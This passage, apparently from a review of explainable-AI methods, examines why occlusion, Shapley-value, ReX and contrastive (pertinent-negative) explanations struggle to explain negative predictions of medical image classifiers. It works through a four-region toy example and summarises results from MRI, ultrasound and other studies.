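### Sufficient and complete explanations

The definitions behind ReX let us state this failure precisely. Let N(x) be the label a classifier N gives an image x. For a set of pixels S, let show(S) be the image with only S visible and the fill everywhere else, and let hide(S) be the image with only S covered.

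S is a sufficient explanation if N(show(S)) = N(x) and no smaller set inside S also has this property. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add the stronger notion of a complete explanation, which requires that N(show(S)) = N(x), N(hide(S)) ≠ N(x), and no smaller set inside S meets both conditions. In one of their photographs, N labels the complete explanation "ladybug" when it is shown alone and labels the rest of the photograph "leaf beetle".

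Suppose the classifier gives the fully covered image the same label as the original. The empty set of pixels is then sufficient. Every other set contains the empty set, so no other set can be minimal, and the empty set is the only sufficient explanation. Kelly and Chockler mention this case in a single remark, as do Chockler and colleagues. For a tumor detector it may be the usual case, since a blank image contains no tumor.

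Covering a complete explanation must change the image's label. The empty set can't be a complete explanation, because covering it leaves the image unchanged. For an image classified as negative, covering the whole image doesn't change the label either if the blank image is also negative. Kelly and Chockler argue that a complete explanation always exists, because the whole image meets the conditions if no smaller set does. Their argument holds only if the blank image has a different label from the original.

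A set between these two extremes could still qualify if covering it changed the label from "no tumor" to "tumor". This is impossible in the four-region classifier with a fill of 0, because covering a region can only lower the logit or leave it unchanged. Trained networks don't always follow this pattern. In the ladybug photograph, adding a few more of the original pixels to a sufficient explanation changed the label to "adolescent newt". A mask might therefore accidentally change a healthy scan's label to "tumor", and some set of pixels would then meet the definition of a complete explanation.

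The table shows the results of applying occlusion and both definitions to the small example, using three fills. The last fill is itself an image, with evidence of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1).

| Image | Fill | Change in logit from covering regions 1, 2, 3, 4 | Sufficient explanation | Complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | −8, 0, 0, 0 | Region 1 | Region 1 |
| Negative | 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | Empty set | None |
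| Positive | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Empty set | None |
| Negative | 0.9 | +7, +7, +7, +7 | All four regions | All four regions |
| Negative | Image with a lesion in region 3 | −1, 0, +7, 0 | Region 3 | Region 3 |

With a fill of 0.9, covering any region of the negative image creates a lesion, so all four regions have to stay visible. This agrees with the rule that "no lesion" requires every region to be clear. But the result is the same for the clean image and every other negative image. ReX's search would also have no basis for dividing one region before another, because all four have equal responsibility.

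Kelly and Chockler allow the fill to come from another image, as in the last row. The explanation is then region 3, because the fill has its lesion there. Integrated Gradients had the same weakness with a diseased reference. Kelly and Chockler also define a version in which the visible pixels must preserve the label with every fill in a set. With four diseased fills, one for each possible lesion location, the explanation would again be all four regions.

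A further refinement takes account of the model's confidence, and one version requires the visible pixels to reach a chosen fraction of the original confidence. The empty set still qualifies, because the probability of "no lesion" is 95.3% for the negative image and 99.3% for a blank one. A stricter version requires exactly the original confidence. Region 1 would be the smallest set that meets this requirement, since on its own it gives a logit of −3 and therefore the same 95.3%. A radiologist might be glad to see the most suspicious region, but that region explains why the probability of "no lesion" isn't higher, and the label would be the same without it.

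The empty set is also the explanation for a false negative. If region 1 contains a real lesion but the classifier registers only 0.2, the evidence and the result are the same as in the negative image. A clinician could not tell from this explanation whether the classifier had missed a lesion.

Kelly and colleagues (2026), who use the output of ReX to build counterfactual images, acknowledge that sufficient and complete explanations are "less insightful" for negative predictions. They explain that masking serves to locate a tumor, and in these cases the model has not found one.

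### How a network reacts to the mask

In the four-region classifier, a fill of 0 means "no evidence", but a real network was probably never trained on images with filled patches and may respond to the patches themselves.

In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how much the choice of fill can matter. They ran ReX on a photograph of an ibex with several different fills. Each fill led to a set of pixels that the network still classified as "ibex", but none of these sets overlapped the animal. No single fill worked best across three networks and three collections of photographs.

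They also point out that a classifier must give every image a label, even one that is a single plain color. For plain images, the probabilities were close to equal across the classes, so a small change could alter the label. This is awkward for the definitions above, which depend on the label of the blank image. If the four-class brain network classified a black square as "no tumor", every negative scan would have an empty explanation. If it classified the square as "glioma" instead, the same negative scans would have explanations with pixels in them, and the glioma scans would have the empty ones.

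Chanchal and colleagues leave the image unchanged and switch off the internal activations that come from the covered region, so they don't need a fill. They tested the resulting explanations by pasting them onto other backgrounds and checking whether the label stayed the same. The method did better than ordinary fills in most comparisons. All of their test photographs came from standard collections of everyday objects and animals.

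For a negative prediction, this method would remove the artifacts but probably not the empty set. When every region is off, the output depends on the network's biases. The four-region classifier would have only its −5 left and would output "no lesion". Chanchal and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks. It needs access to the layers, so it would not work on a closed commercial model.

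Another remedy is a more realistic fill. Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, warn that blur and noise can resemble disease or produce tissue that no body contains. They trained a network on healthy scans to fill gaps with plausible healthy tissue. On mammograms, the classifier's AUROC was 0.89 on the original images and remained 0.89 when they filled gaps in healthy areas. It fell to 0.86 when they replaced diseased areas. The fill itself therefore seemed to disturb the classifier very little, though replacing diseased areas also had only a modest effect.

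Lenis and colleagues look for the smallest area they can replace with healthy tissue to bring the probability of disease down to the decision threshold or below. On a scan with a negative prediction, the probability is already that low, so the smallest area is zero. A better healthy fill can't help because, like the healthy references of Geiger and colleagues, it would barely change a healthy scan.

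### Black-box tools on brain MRI

*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) compares four black-box tools with Grad-CAM on brain scans. The dataset has 3,929 MRI slices from 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumor. The network sorts slices into "tumor" and "no tumor" with about 91% accuracy.

For each tool, the researchers obtained a set of pixels sufficient for the network to output "tumor" and compared it with a radiologist's outline. Their main measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They also devised a penalized version, which averages the Dice coefficient with scores for similar size and closeness. The last column shows the average number of separate patches per explanation.

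| Tool | Dice | Penalized Dice | Separate patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.41 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 0.33 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |

ReX did best on every measure, though its overlap with the tumor was limited and varied widely between slices (a standard deviation of 0.20). The study covers only one network and one dataset, and some of the researchers had developed ReX. The researchers ran the tools largely on default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

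RISE often failed by marking the front of the head or most of the image. Its masks covered only about 10% of a slice at a time, and 77% of the masked images kept the label "tumor". Because so few masks changed the label, the heatmap values were too high. This problem is relevant to negative scans because no mask changes the label on the negative image in the small example.

For some slices in which the network had detected a tumor, SHAP gave a value of zero everywhere because none of its masks changed the network's output. The same result would be unremarkable on a healthy slice, and nobody could tell whether SHAP had failed or there had been nothing to find.

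LIME divided each slice into about 40 segments, most of them larger than the relevant anatomy. By default, it masks a segment by replacing it with the segment's average brightness, which changes little because an MRI slice is fairly uniform. It would change nothing in the four-region example, where each region is a single number. Some of ReX's explanations had straight edges that cut through the tumor. Like the other tools, ReX also sometimes marked the eyeballs, which the network seemed to treat as signs of cancer.

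The researchers tested no negative predictions. They left out the 2,559 slices without a tumor because there was "no clear definition" of an explanation for a negative classification. Of the 1,370 slices with a tumor, they also removed the 118 (about 9%) that the network had wrongly classified as "no tumor". A clinician would most need an explanation in these cases. Members of the same group later proposed a definition in the 2025 paper by Kelly and colleagues.

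We can still work out roughly what ReX would have returned. If the network had classified a fully covered slice as "tumor", ReX would have stopped at a single pixel on the tumor slices and could not have matched the outlines as well as it did. The network must therefore have classified a slice covered with ReX's fill as "no tumor", the only other class. The empty set would then have been the sufficient explanation for all the negative predictions, including the 118 missed tumors.

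The study's measures would not have worked on healthy slices either. A healthy slice has no outline, so the Dice coefficient is 0 for an explanation that marks any pixels and undefined (0/0) for one that marks none.

### Missed nodules in thyroid ultrasound

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, produced maps for negative cases, using a dataset of 14,171 ultrasound images from 970 Vietnamese patients. Their network is an object detector, which draws boxes around suspected nodules instead of giving the whole image one label. The first stage proposes 300 boxes that might contain something, and the second predicts which of them contain a nodule and adjusts their position.

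Seven of the nine explanation methods in the study, including LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM, explain a box from the second stage. If the detector finds no nodule, these methods have no box or score to explain and can't run. A whole-image classifier at least gives them a score.

The other two methods were designed for negative cases and use the proposals from the first stage. Kernel density estimation turns the centers of the proposed boxes into a smooth map of where proposals are most likely. The density map counts how many proposed boxes cover each pixel.

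In Nguyen and colleagues' examples without a detected nodule, the first map was concentrated around a corner of the image and the second was hottest along the border. They conclude that the detector was not focusing on anything inside the image. Zhang and colleagues studied a face classifier whose heatmaps also moved to the corners for some absent attributes. A reader would be wrong to take the color in these areas for a finding.

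The maps looked much the same whether the thyroid was healthy or the detector had missed a nodule, so a doctor could not have used them to spot the error. They could help an engineer who already knew about the error work out which stage had failed. If few of the proposed boxes covered the missed nodule, the first stage had probably failed to pick it out, and if many did, the second stage had rejected them.

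## Shapley values and the sharing out of a negative score

The effect of covering one region can depend on which other regions are visible. For example, if the fill contains a lesion, covering a second region after the first may not change the score further. Shapley methods handle this by averaging a region's effect over all combinations of visible regions. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s, as a fair way to divide what a group earns together.

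The participants in such a game are players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A function v gives the amount v(S) that coalition S earns. The marginal contribution of player i to S is the extra amount S earns when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of player i is the average of these contributions over all the orders in which the players could join:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

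Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the pixels or regions of an image as the players. The amount v(S) is the model's score when only the regions in S are visible and the reference image fills the rest.

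*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. Regions that always contribute equally get equal values, and a region that never changes the score gets 0. If a model's score is the sum of two other scores, each region's Shapley value is the sum of its values for those two scores. The fourth property, efficiency, is that the values add up to the image's score minus the reference's score.

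As with Integrated Gradients, there is almost nothing to share out when the scan and the reference are both healthy, because their scores are nearly equal. Each region's share is close to zero if the two images also look alike, as with the healthy versions that Geiger and colleagues generate, but large positive and negative shares can cancel out if the images look different.

### Results on the four regions

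With four regions there are only 16 coalitions, so we can compute the values exactly. For the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a healthy reference of zeros, the lesion logit starts at −5. If region 1 joins first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, it raises the logit by 2. If it joins later, another region has already raised the logit by 1, so region 1 adds only 1. Its average contribution is 1.25. Each of the other regions adds 1 if it joins first and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.25.

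| Reference | Evidence in the reference | Shapley values for the negative image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 in every region | 1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | +2 |
| Neutral | 0.5 in every region | −0.75, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75 | −3 |
| Diseased in every region | 0.9 in every region | −1.75, −1.75, −1.75, −1.75 | −7 |
| Diseased in region 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0, −7.5, 0 | −7 |
| Average over four references, each diseased in one region | 0.9 in one region, 0.1 elsewhere | −1.375, −1.875, −1.875, −1.875 | −7 |

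With the healthy reference, all four Shapley values count as evidence for a lesion, even though the output is "no lesion". With the same reference, the positive image's values are (8.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values don't assign any of the reference's score of −5 to a region.

When the reference image is diseased in all four regions, the logit stays at 4 while any region still shows the reference's lesion. It falls to −3 only when the last region is replaced with the same region of the image being explained. Each region is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the −7 change. For the same pair of images, Integrated Gradients gave the whole −7 to region 1. The even division better fits the rule that "no lesion" requires every region to be clear.

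The even division is almost useless as a heatmap, though. The clean image would get −2.25 in every region, and an image with a much more suspicious region 1, at 0.4, would get −1.25 in every region. After rescaling, all of these maps are the same flat color. Each region's share also shrinks as the regions get smaller. With 196 patches and a classifier that still used the maximum, each patch would get about −0.04.

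The even division can still show which regions a classifier checked and reveal a blind spot. For the earlier example of a faulty classifier that registers 0 for region 4 on every image, the Shapley values become −2.33 for regions 1 to 3 and 0 for region 4, although the logit is unchanged. On a real scan, however, the reference would need a realistic lesion in every region, which is hard to produce.

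Averaging over the four single-lesion references also recovers some detail. Region 1 has the negative value closest to zero because its reading is the highest, so revealing it does the least to rule out a lesion.

### How the mix of references sets the sign

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that a reference of zeros gives no attribution to any feature whose value is zero. If features record whether something is present, each absent one therefore gets 0. For example, the clean image has values of (0, 0, 0, 0) even though its logit is −5. They propose using a neutral reference on the decision boundary instead. For the negative image, this gives the right sign but the same flat map. They tested the method on artificial data and credit card records. It would not suit a deep image network, because the computation needed to find such a reference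 grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

An all-zero reference causes a similar problem in dark areas, because their pixel values are already close to zero. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) reports that a single all-zero reference gave the darker parts of small photographs low attributions, and that using 1,000 randomly chosen references corrected this. Healthy lungs are dark on a chest X-ray, so the correction matters for scans without disease.

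But with many references, the total depends on how many of them are diseased. If nine in ten are like the clean image and one in ten has 0.9 in every region, the negative image gets (0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). If half are diseased, it gets (−0.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75). Every region changes sign, although the image and the classifier are the same. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI for microscope slides, recommends that studies report their reference data and how they sampled it. It describes SHAP for whole-image networks as still experimental.

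A reference can also be anatomical. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) explains a classifier that represents the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, as a cloud of points. The method replaces a point by moving it to an outer hull that encloses every hippocampus in the dataset. Replacing the point with zeros would move it to the origin, which has no anatomical meaning. Even a healthy hippocampus would differ somewhat from the hull, so its points can still receive attributions.

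### How h-Shap narrows the search

The number of coalitions doubles with every added player. For an image of only 10 × 10 pixels, the exact calculation would take tens of trillions of years at a billion model evaluations per second. Most SHAP software therefore approximates the values. h-Shap, a method by Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, avoids most of this computation by relying on the multiple-instance assumption.

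In their version, each part of the image either contains the target or does not. Let f be a classifier that outputs 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and let X_C be the image with only the parts in C visible. The assumption is

f(X_C) = 1 if and only if at least one part in C contains the target.

The rest of X_C shows the average of the training images, which must not contain the target itself. The search then runs as follows:

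1. Divide the image into four quadrants and treat them as four players.
2. Run the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible quadrants and compute the four exact Shapley values.
3. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold, such as 0.
4. Divide each remaining quadrant in the same way, with the rest of the image covered, until the pieces reach a chosen minimum size.
5. Give the remaining pieces equal values that add up to 1, and give every other pixel 0.

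Discarding a quadrant is safe under the assumption, because if a quadrant doesn't contain the target, no part of it does. The equal values in the last step are also exact, because if k parts contain the target, they are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1/k.

The search needs at most 16 · k · log₄(n) evaluations for an image of n pixels. For a 1,024 × 1,024 image with one relevant pixel (k = 1), the limit is 160. In practice, the minimum patch size has to fit the target. When the researchers reduced it to 5 × 5 pixels on blood smears, the map broke down because the network could not recognize such a small part of a cell.

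h-Shap was compared with other methods on three tasks: finding crosses among other colored shapes, malaria parasites at one stage of growth in blood smears, and green traffic lights in street scenes. Results were measured by F1 score, which for pixels is the same as the Dice coefficient. On all three tasks, h-Shap scored higher than the other Shapley methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but it was less accurate.

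### What h-Shap returns without the target

All of the test images were true positives: 600 images with crosses, 112 smears and 300 street scenes. The malaria test set also had 120 smears without the parasite stage in question, but the researchers report no maps for them. We can work out what the algorithm would return for these smears.

If the assumption holds and the target is absent, every combination of quadrants gives 0. All four Shapley values are then 0, the search stops after 16 evaluations, and the map is blank. The blank map is correct, since no quadrant changed the output, but it is the same for every negative image, including a false negative in which the classifier fails to register the target.

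Real classifiers output a continuous score, and small differences in that score can make the search continue. The researchers used a fixed threshold of 0 and a relative threshold that keeps values at or above the 70th percentile. The table shows both applied to the small example, along with a fixed threshold of 2. The fill is 0, each region is one quadrant, and the percentile uses linear interpolation.

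| Score and threshold | Regions marked in the negative image | Regions marked in the positive image |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no output, above 0 | None | Region 1 |
| Yes/no output, 70th percentile | All four | Region 1 |
| Logit, above 0 | All four | All four |
| Logit, above 2 | None | Region 1 |
| Logit, 70th percentile | Region 1 | Region 1 |

A relative threshold always keeps at least one value, because the highest value is never below the 70th percentile. When applied to the logit, it gives the two images identical maps, and the equal values assigned in the last step hide the fact that region 1 contributed 1.25 in one image and 8.25 in the other. The user needs a fixed threshold above the small values typical of negative scans to get a blank map for the negative image and a useful one for the positive image. Choosing that threshold would require running the method on negative scans.

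Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*, used h-Shap to look for bleeding in head CT examinations. An examination is positive if any of its roughly 35 images shows bleeding. Their network accepts any number of images, so h-Shap can leave some out without replacing them with a reference.

The researchers trained the model on random subsets of each examination and kept at least ten images in each, because a smaller subset of a positive examination might miss the bleeding and carry the wrong label. This can't happen with a negative examination, because every subset of it is also negative. For the same reason, leaving images out of a negative examination would give h-Shap very little information. The researchers searched for the relevant images only in examinations that the model had classified as positive, and scored the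 resulting heatmaps on true positives.

### Regions that follow the image

Quadrants can cut an object in half. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) start from the edges in the image and then merge neighboring segments that the model scores similarly. They share out the score with the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. While the members of one group join one at a time, every other group is either wholly present or wholly absent.

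The test of O-Shap used a ResNet50 network and photographs of 50 kinds of object. The overlap column gives the mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the explanation and the object divided by the total area they cover.

| Method | Overlap with the object | Bounding-box score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.278 | 0.615 | 3.65 |
| h-Shap | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.48 |
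| O-Shap | 0.338 | 0.471 | 2.52 |

O-Shap follows an object's outline more closely than h-Shap, but it takes about five times as long and does slightly worse on bounding boxes. The researchers also show a brain scan on which O-Shap's values are concentrated on the tumor while SHAP's are scattered across the brain. They report no results for scans without a tumor.

Grouping can create differences that the image does not contain. For example, suppthe reference is diseased everywhere, and region 1 of the negative image forms one group while regions 2 to 4 form another. Each group joins last half the time, so region 1 gets −3.5 and the others get −1.17 each. Region 1's value is three times that of the others only because it is alone in its group. With two groups of two, every region would again get −1.75. The model's scores can't be used to choose the grouping either, because with this reference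 every region scores 4 when shown on its own.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups from neighboring pixels with similar colors, then repeatedly splits whichever group has the largest total Shapley value. This locates supporting evidence efficiently, but it splits groups with negative totals last, so evidence against the target may appear only as coarse patches.

### What a negative value can show

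A negative Shapley value means that revealing a region lowers the target's score on average, and sometimes the cause is visible in the image. Suppose that the four-region classifier also subtracts 3 from the lesion logit when it detects a benign feature, and that region 2 of the negative image contains one. With the healthy reference, the values become (1.25, −2.75, 0.25, 0.25). Blue on region 2 would then be a real explanation, because a reader could look there and find the feature.

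With the diseased reference, the values are (−1.75, −4.75, −1.75, −1.75), and the whole map is blue. Regions 1, 3 and 4 are blue only because the reference has a lesion there and the image does not. The map cannot show what such a lesion would have looked like, because its pixels are in the reference. Comparing the two maps helps to separate the cases, because only region 2 stays negative with a healthy reference. Visible negative evidence like that in region 2 also differs from a pertinent negative, which is something that must stay absent.

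*MorphoSHAP* (2026) assigns scores to shapes of different types and sizes and describes the result in words, for example by stating that a certain complex shape counts against the prediction. These descriptions can refer only to shapes that are in the image. Rashid and colleagues explain a classifier of facial attributes, such as eyeglasses, by marking regions that raise a score in red and regions that lower it in blue. Bare skin around the eyes could reasonably be blue for eyeglasses, because it is visible where the glasses would be. A healthy brain may have no such feature in any particular place.

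h-Shap cannot display negative evidence at all, since it discards every region with a negative value. This is harmless if the multiple-instance assumption holds, but Raff and Holt's experiments showed that trained networks can break it. If a suspicious spot worth +2 and a benign feature worth −3 were in the same quadrant, the total would be −1. The search would discard the quadrant, along with the spot that a radiologist would want to see.

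*Enhancing Diagnostic in 3D COVID-19 Pneumonia CT-scans through Explainable Uncertainty Bayesian Quantification* (2025) includes SHAP maps of a false negative. The scan's label was mild pneumonia, but the network gave "no pneumonia" a probability of 65%. The paper describes blue areas around the edge of the lungs on the "no pneumonia" map and interprets them as signs of pneumonia. On the "pneumonia" map, it describes red areas in the central lungs. Either map could give a clinician a reason to re-examine the scan.

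The two probabilities add up to 1, however, so each feature's exact Shapley value for one class is the negative of its value for the other. Any area that is blue on one map should therefore be red on the other. Either the paper describes different parts of a single pattern, or its approximation of the Shapley values was inaccurate.

The maps also divide up a small total. About 60% of the scans in the categories used to develop the network were normal. If the reference images had the same mix and the network classified them well, their average probability of "no pneumonia" would be about 60%. All the positive and negative values on that map would then add up to only 5 percentage points. The paper's other SHAP example is a severe case that the network detected, so the paper has no map of a healthy scan for comparison.

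## Pertinent negatives: naming what must stay absent

In medicine, a pertinent negative is an absence that matters to a diagnosis. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the missing sputum and chills point to flu. A finding that is present and supports the diagnosis is a pertinent positive.

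The researchers wanted explanations of the same form for neural networks, in which an image belongs to a class because some features are present and others are absent. Their Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) searches for both sets of features. For the absent features, it lists only a small addition that would move the image into the nearest other class, not everything the image lacks.

### How the method searches

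Let x be the image, t the class the network gave it, P_i the network's score for class i, and δ the change in each pixel. To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimizes

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where f(δ) = max[ P_t(x + δ) − max_{i≠t} P_i(x + δ), −κ ].

- f(δ), a hinge loss, is the lead of the original class over its strongest rival. It falls as the rival catches up and overtakes, but it stops falling once the rival leads by κ. The number c sets how much this term counts.
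- β‖δ‖₁ is β times the sum of the absolute changes. It pushes most changes to exactly zero, so only a few pixels differ.
- ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, which discourages large changes to single pixels.
- AE is an autoencoder. It reconstructs familiar-looking images well and odd ones badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a penalty for unrealistic results. Without a good autoencoder, γ is 0.

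In the digit images the researchers used, a black pixel means nothing is there. CEM can make pixels brighter but not darker, so whatever it finds is something the image lacks. Adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a network, use similar mathematics but can make pixels either brighter or darker.

The search starts from δ = 0. At each step, it adjusts δ to lower the total, sets the smallest changes to zero and undoes any that break the add-only rule. It runs 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c and multiplies c by ten whenever the class has not changed. Of all the additions that changed the class, it keeps the one with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

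For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the image to keep, and everything else becomes 0. The function to minimize is

c · max[ max_{i≠t} P_i(δ) − P_t(δ), −κ ] + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂².

The hinge loss is now lower when the classifier still predicts the original class from δ alone. The result resembles a sufficient explanation with a fill of 0, except that CEM can also dim a pixel without removing it.

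### One half of the explanation

With κ = 0, the method gives the following results for the four-region classifier's evidence values. Each amount is a limit, and the actual value would have to be slightly higher to cross the threshold.

| Image | Prediction | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | No lesion | Nothing | 0.3 more evidence in region 1 |
| Clean | No lesion | Nothing | 0.5 in any one region |
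| Positive | Lesion | 0.5 in region 1 | None |

In the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), adding 0.4 to any other region would also produce a lesion. With the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, the penalty for that addition is 0.20, compared with 0.12 for region 1. The positive image has no pertinent negative because extra evidence never lowers the lesion logit.

The pertinent positive of a negative prediction is empty here, like the sufficient explanation, because the classifier already labels a blank image "no lesion". In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) describe this case for any classifier that gives the all-zero input the same class as the original. They consider an empty pertinent positive uninformative and suggest showing only the pertinent negative, or requiring the pertinent positive to keep some features.

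Pertinent negatives are therefore the more useful half for predictions of absence, and they can explain this classifier's negative images, which most of the earlier methods could not. But all four regions have to be clear, and CEM identifies only the one where a lesion would need the least extra evidence. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to help most when two classes are similar, such as flu and pneumonia, because telling a microwave from an airplane would involve so many that they would overwhelm the user. A healthy scan may look much like a diseased one, but it also has many pertinent negatives because a tumor could appear in many places.

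The explanation is the same for a false negative in which the classifier registers a real lesion in region 1 as only 0.2. It would at least direct the clinician to the right region, but only because the classifier had registered something there.

### Digits, invoices and brain connections

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested CEM on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Their network, trained on 60,000 images, was 99.4% accurate. In one example, it classified a digit as a 3. The pertinent positive was a set of pixels that still looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the digit into a 5, so the network classified the digit as a 3 partly because that line was missing.

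The autoencoder made many of the additions easier to recognize. Without it, the line that turned a 4 into a 9 was faint. When CEM turned a 0 into an 8, the autoencoder led it to add pixels to the bottom loop too, so the two holes were similar in size.

The next test used a company's invoices, which a team of reviewers had labeled as low, medium or high risk. A network learned to predict the label from yes/no facts about each invoice and vendor, with 91.6% accuracy. Experts then judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each predicted class. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% of the supporting features from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and 86.6% of those from LIME. The gap between CEM and LRP is about one invoice. The experts also accepted 94.7% of CEM's pertinent negatives, which the other two methods don't provide.

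Absence has a clear meaning for yes/no facts. One invoice was low-risk because the company had registered the vendor and the vendor had a recognized business number, and because the vendor was not in a high-risk country. For a high-risk invoice, the pertinent negatives were two reassuring facts that were missing, vendor registration and a recognized business number. A medium-risk invoice could have moved toward low or high risk, and CEM reported only the smaller change, which was toward high risk.

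The third test, the closest to medicine, used functional MRI recordings of brain activity over time from 147 autistic and 146 typical people in the ABIDE I dataset. The researchers divided each brain into 200 regions and calculated how strongly the activity of each pair rose and fell together. They kept only the positive correlations, so 0 meant that a pair had no positive correlation. A single-layer network classified each person from these numbers, and the researchers examined the explanations for five people from each predicted group.

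| Predicted group | Pertinent positives | Pertinent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | Mostly the visual network, in four of five people | Mostly the default mode network, in all five |
| Typical | The default mode network, in all five | The visual network |

The default mode network is a group of brain regions active when a person is at rest. For the typical group, the prediction of absence was explained by certain missing connections involving the visual network. The researchers note that the pattern agrees with earlier studies of autism. However, the classifier was right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the larger group. An explanation of such a weak classifier isn't good evidence about autism, and ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

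In all three tests, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. CEM only accepts solutions that meet these conditions, so the 100% success rate shows that the search found a solution each time, not that the additions made sense to a person.

### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

A pertinent negative is easily confused with a negatively relevant feature, which is something in the image that counts against the prediction. One of the handwritten 4s had both. LRP, which passes the network's score back through the layers to the pixels, gave a negative value to a small curve at the upper left that made the digit less like a 4. CEM marked the gap at the top, where the absence of a line supported the 4 because a line there would have made the digit a 9.

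In the negative image of the four-region example, the methods mark region 1 for opposite reasons. Occlusion and SHAP with a healthy reference mark it because the 0.2 that is present counts against "no lesion". CEM marks it because the further 0.3 is missing, which supports "no lesion". A reader who sees only a highlighted region can't tell which reason applies.

Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that people who ask why an image is in a class want the evidence for that class, and that evidence against it is secondary. This seems right for someone who accepts the prediction and wants to understand it, but a clinician who suspects a false negative may care more about the evidence against it.

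### What counts as "nothing here"

CEM can add something to an image only if some pixel value means that nothing is there, as black does in images of digits. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in natural images can carry meaning, so it is unclear whether a model relies on the black pixels or on the absence of a concept.

Dhurandhar and colleagues had anticipated the problem for color images and proposed treating the most prominent pixel value, such as the median or the most common value, as "no signal" and any change from it as an addition. This might work for an object on a plain background, but in a brain MRI the most common value is often the black around the head, which doesn't show what healthy tissue looks like.

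The add-only rule also causes a problem when a disease removes something, as a collapsed lung can remove the normal lung boundary. A search that can only brighten pixels can't erase that boundary by darkening it, so it might miss the most natural way to change a healthy X-ray into a diseased one.

Members of the original group later acknowledged much of this in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019). They call the assumption that 0 means absence potentially unrealistic, and add that a blank image, which many explanation methods treat as containing no information, may itself get a confident classification. Their version gives each feature its own base value, ideally chosen by the user. Otherwise, it uses the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones. Adding to a feature then means moving it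 away from its base value in either direction. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, but they designed and tested it for tabular data, such as loan applications.

If scans are aligned and come mostly from healthy people, the median of each pixel would give a rough picture of normal anatomy. A departure from that median could then represent a bright tumor or a dark gap, but it could equally represent a harmless difference between people. Seldon's *CEM*, the documentation for a software version of the method, calls the median or mean a naive choice and recommends using knowledge of the field.

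Artelt and Hammer drop the add-only rule. They define a pertinent negative as the smallest change, measured by ‖δ‖₁, that gives the input a different class. This removes the need for a "no signal" value, but it turns a pertinent negative into an ordinary counterfactual, which may delete features as well as add them. Suppose region 1 has evidence of 0.6 and region 2 again has the benign feature that subtracts 3 from the logit. The logit is −2, so the output is "no lesion". Erasing the benign feature would change the output, but this shows that the prediction depends on a feature that is present.

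### Adding concepts instead of brightness

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, kept the rule but changed what it applies to. They point out that brightening pixels can erase an object. For example, a dark shape on a gray background disappears when its pixels are raised to the same gray, although CEM would count this as an addition.

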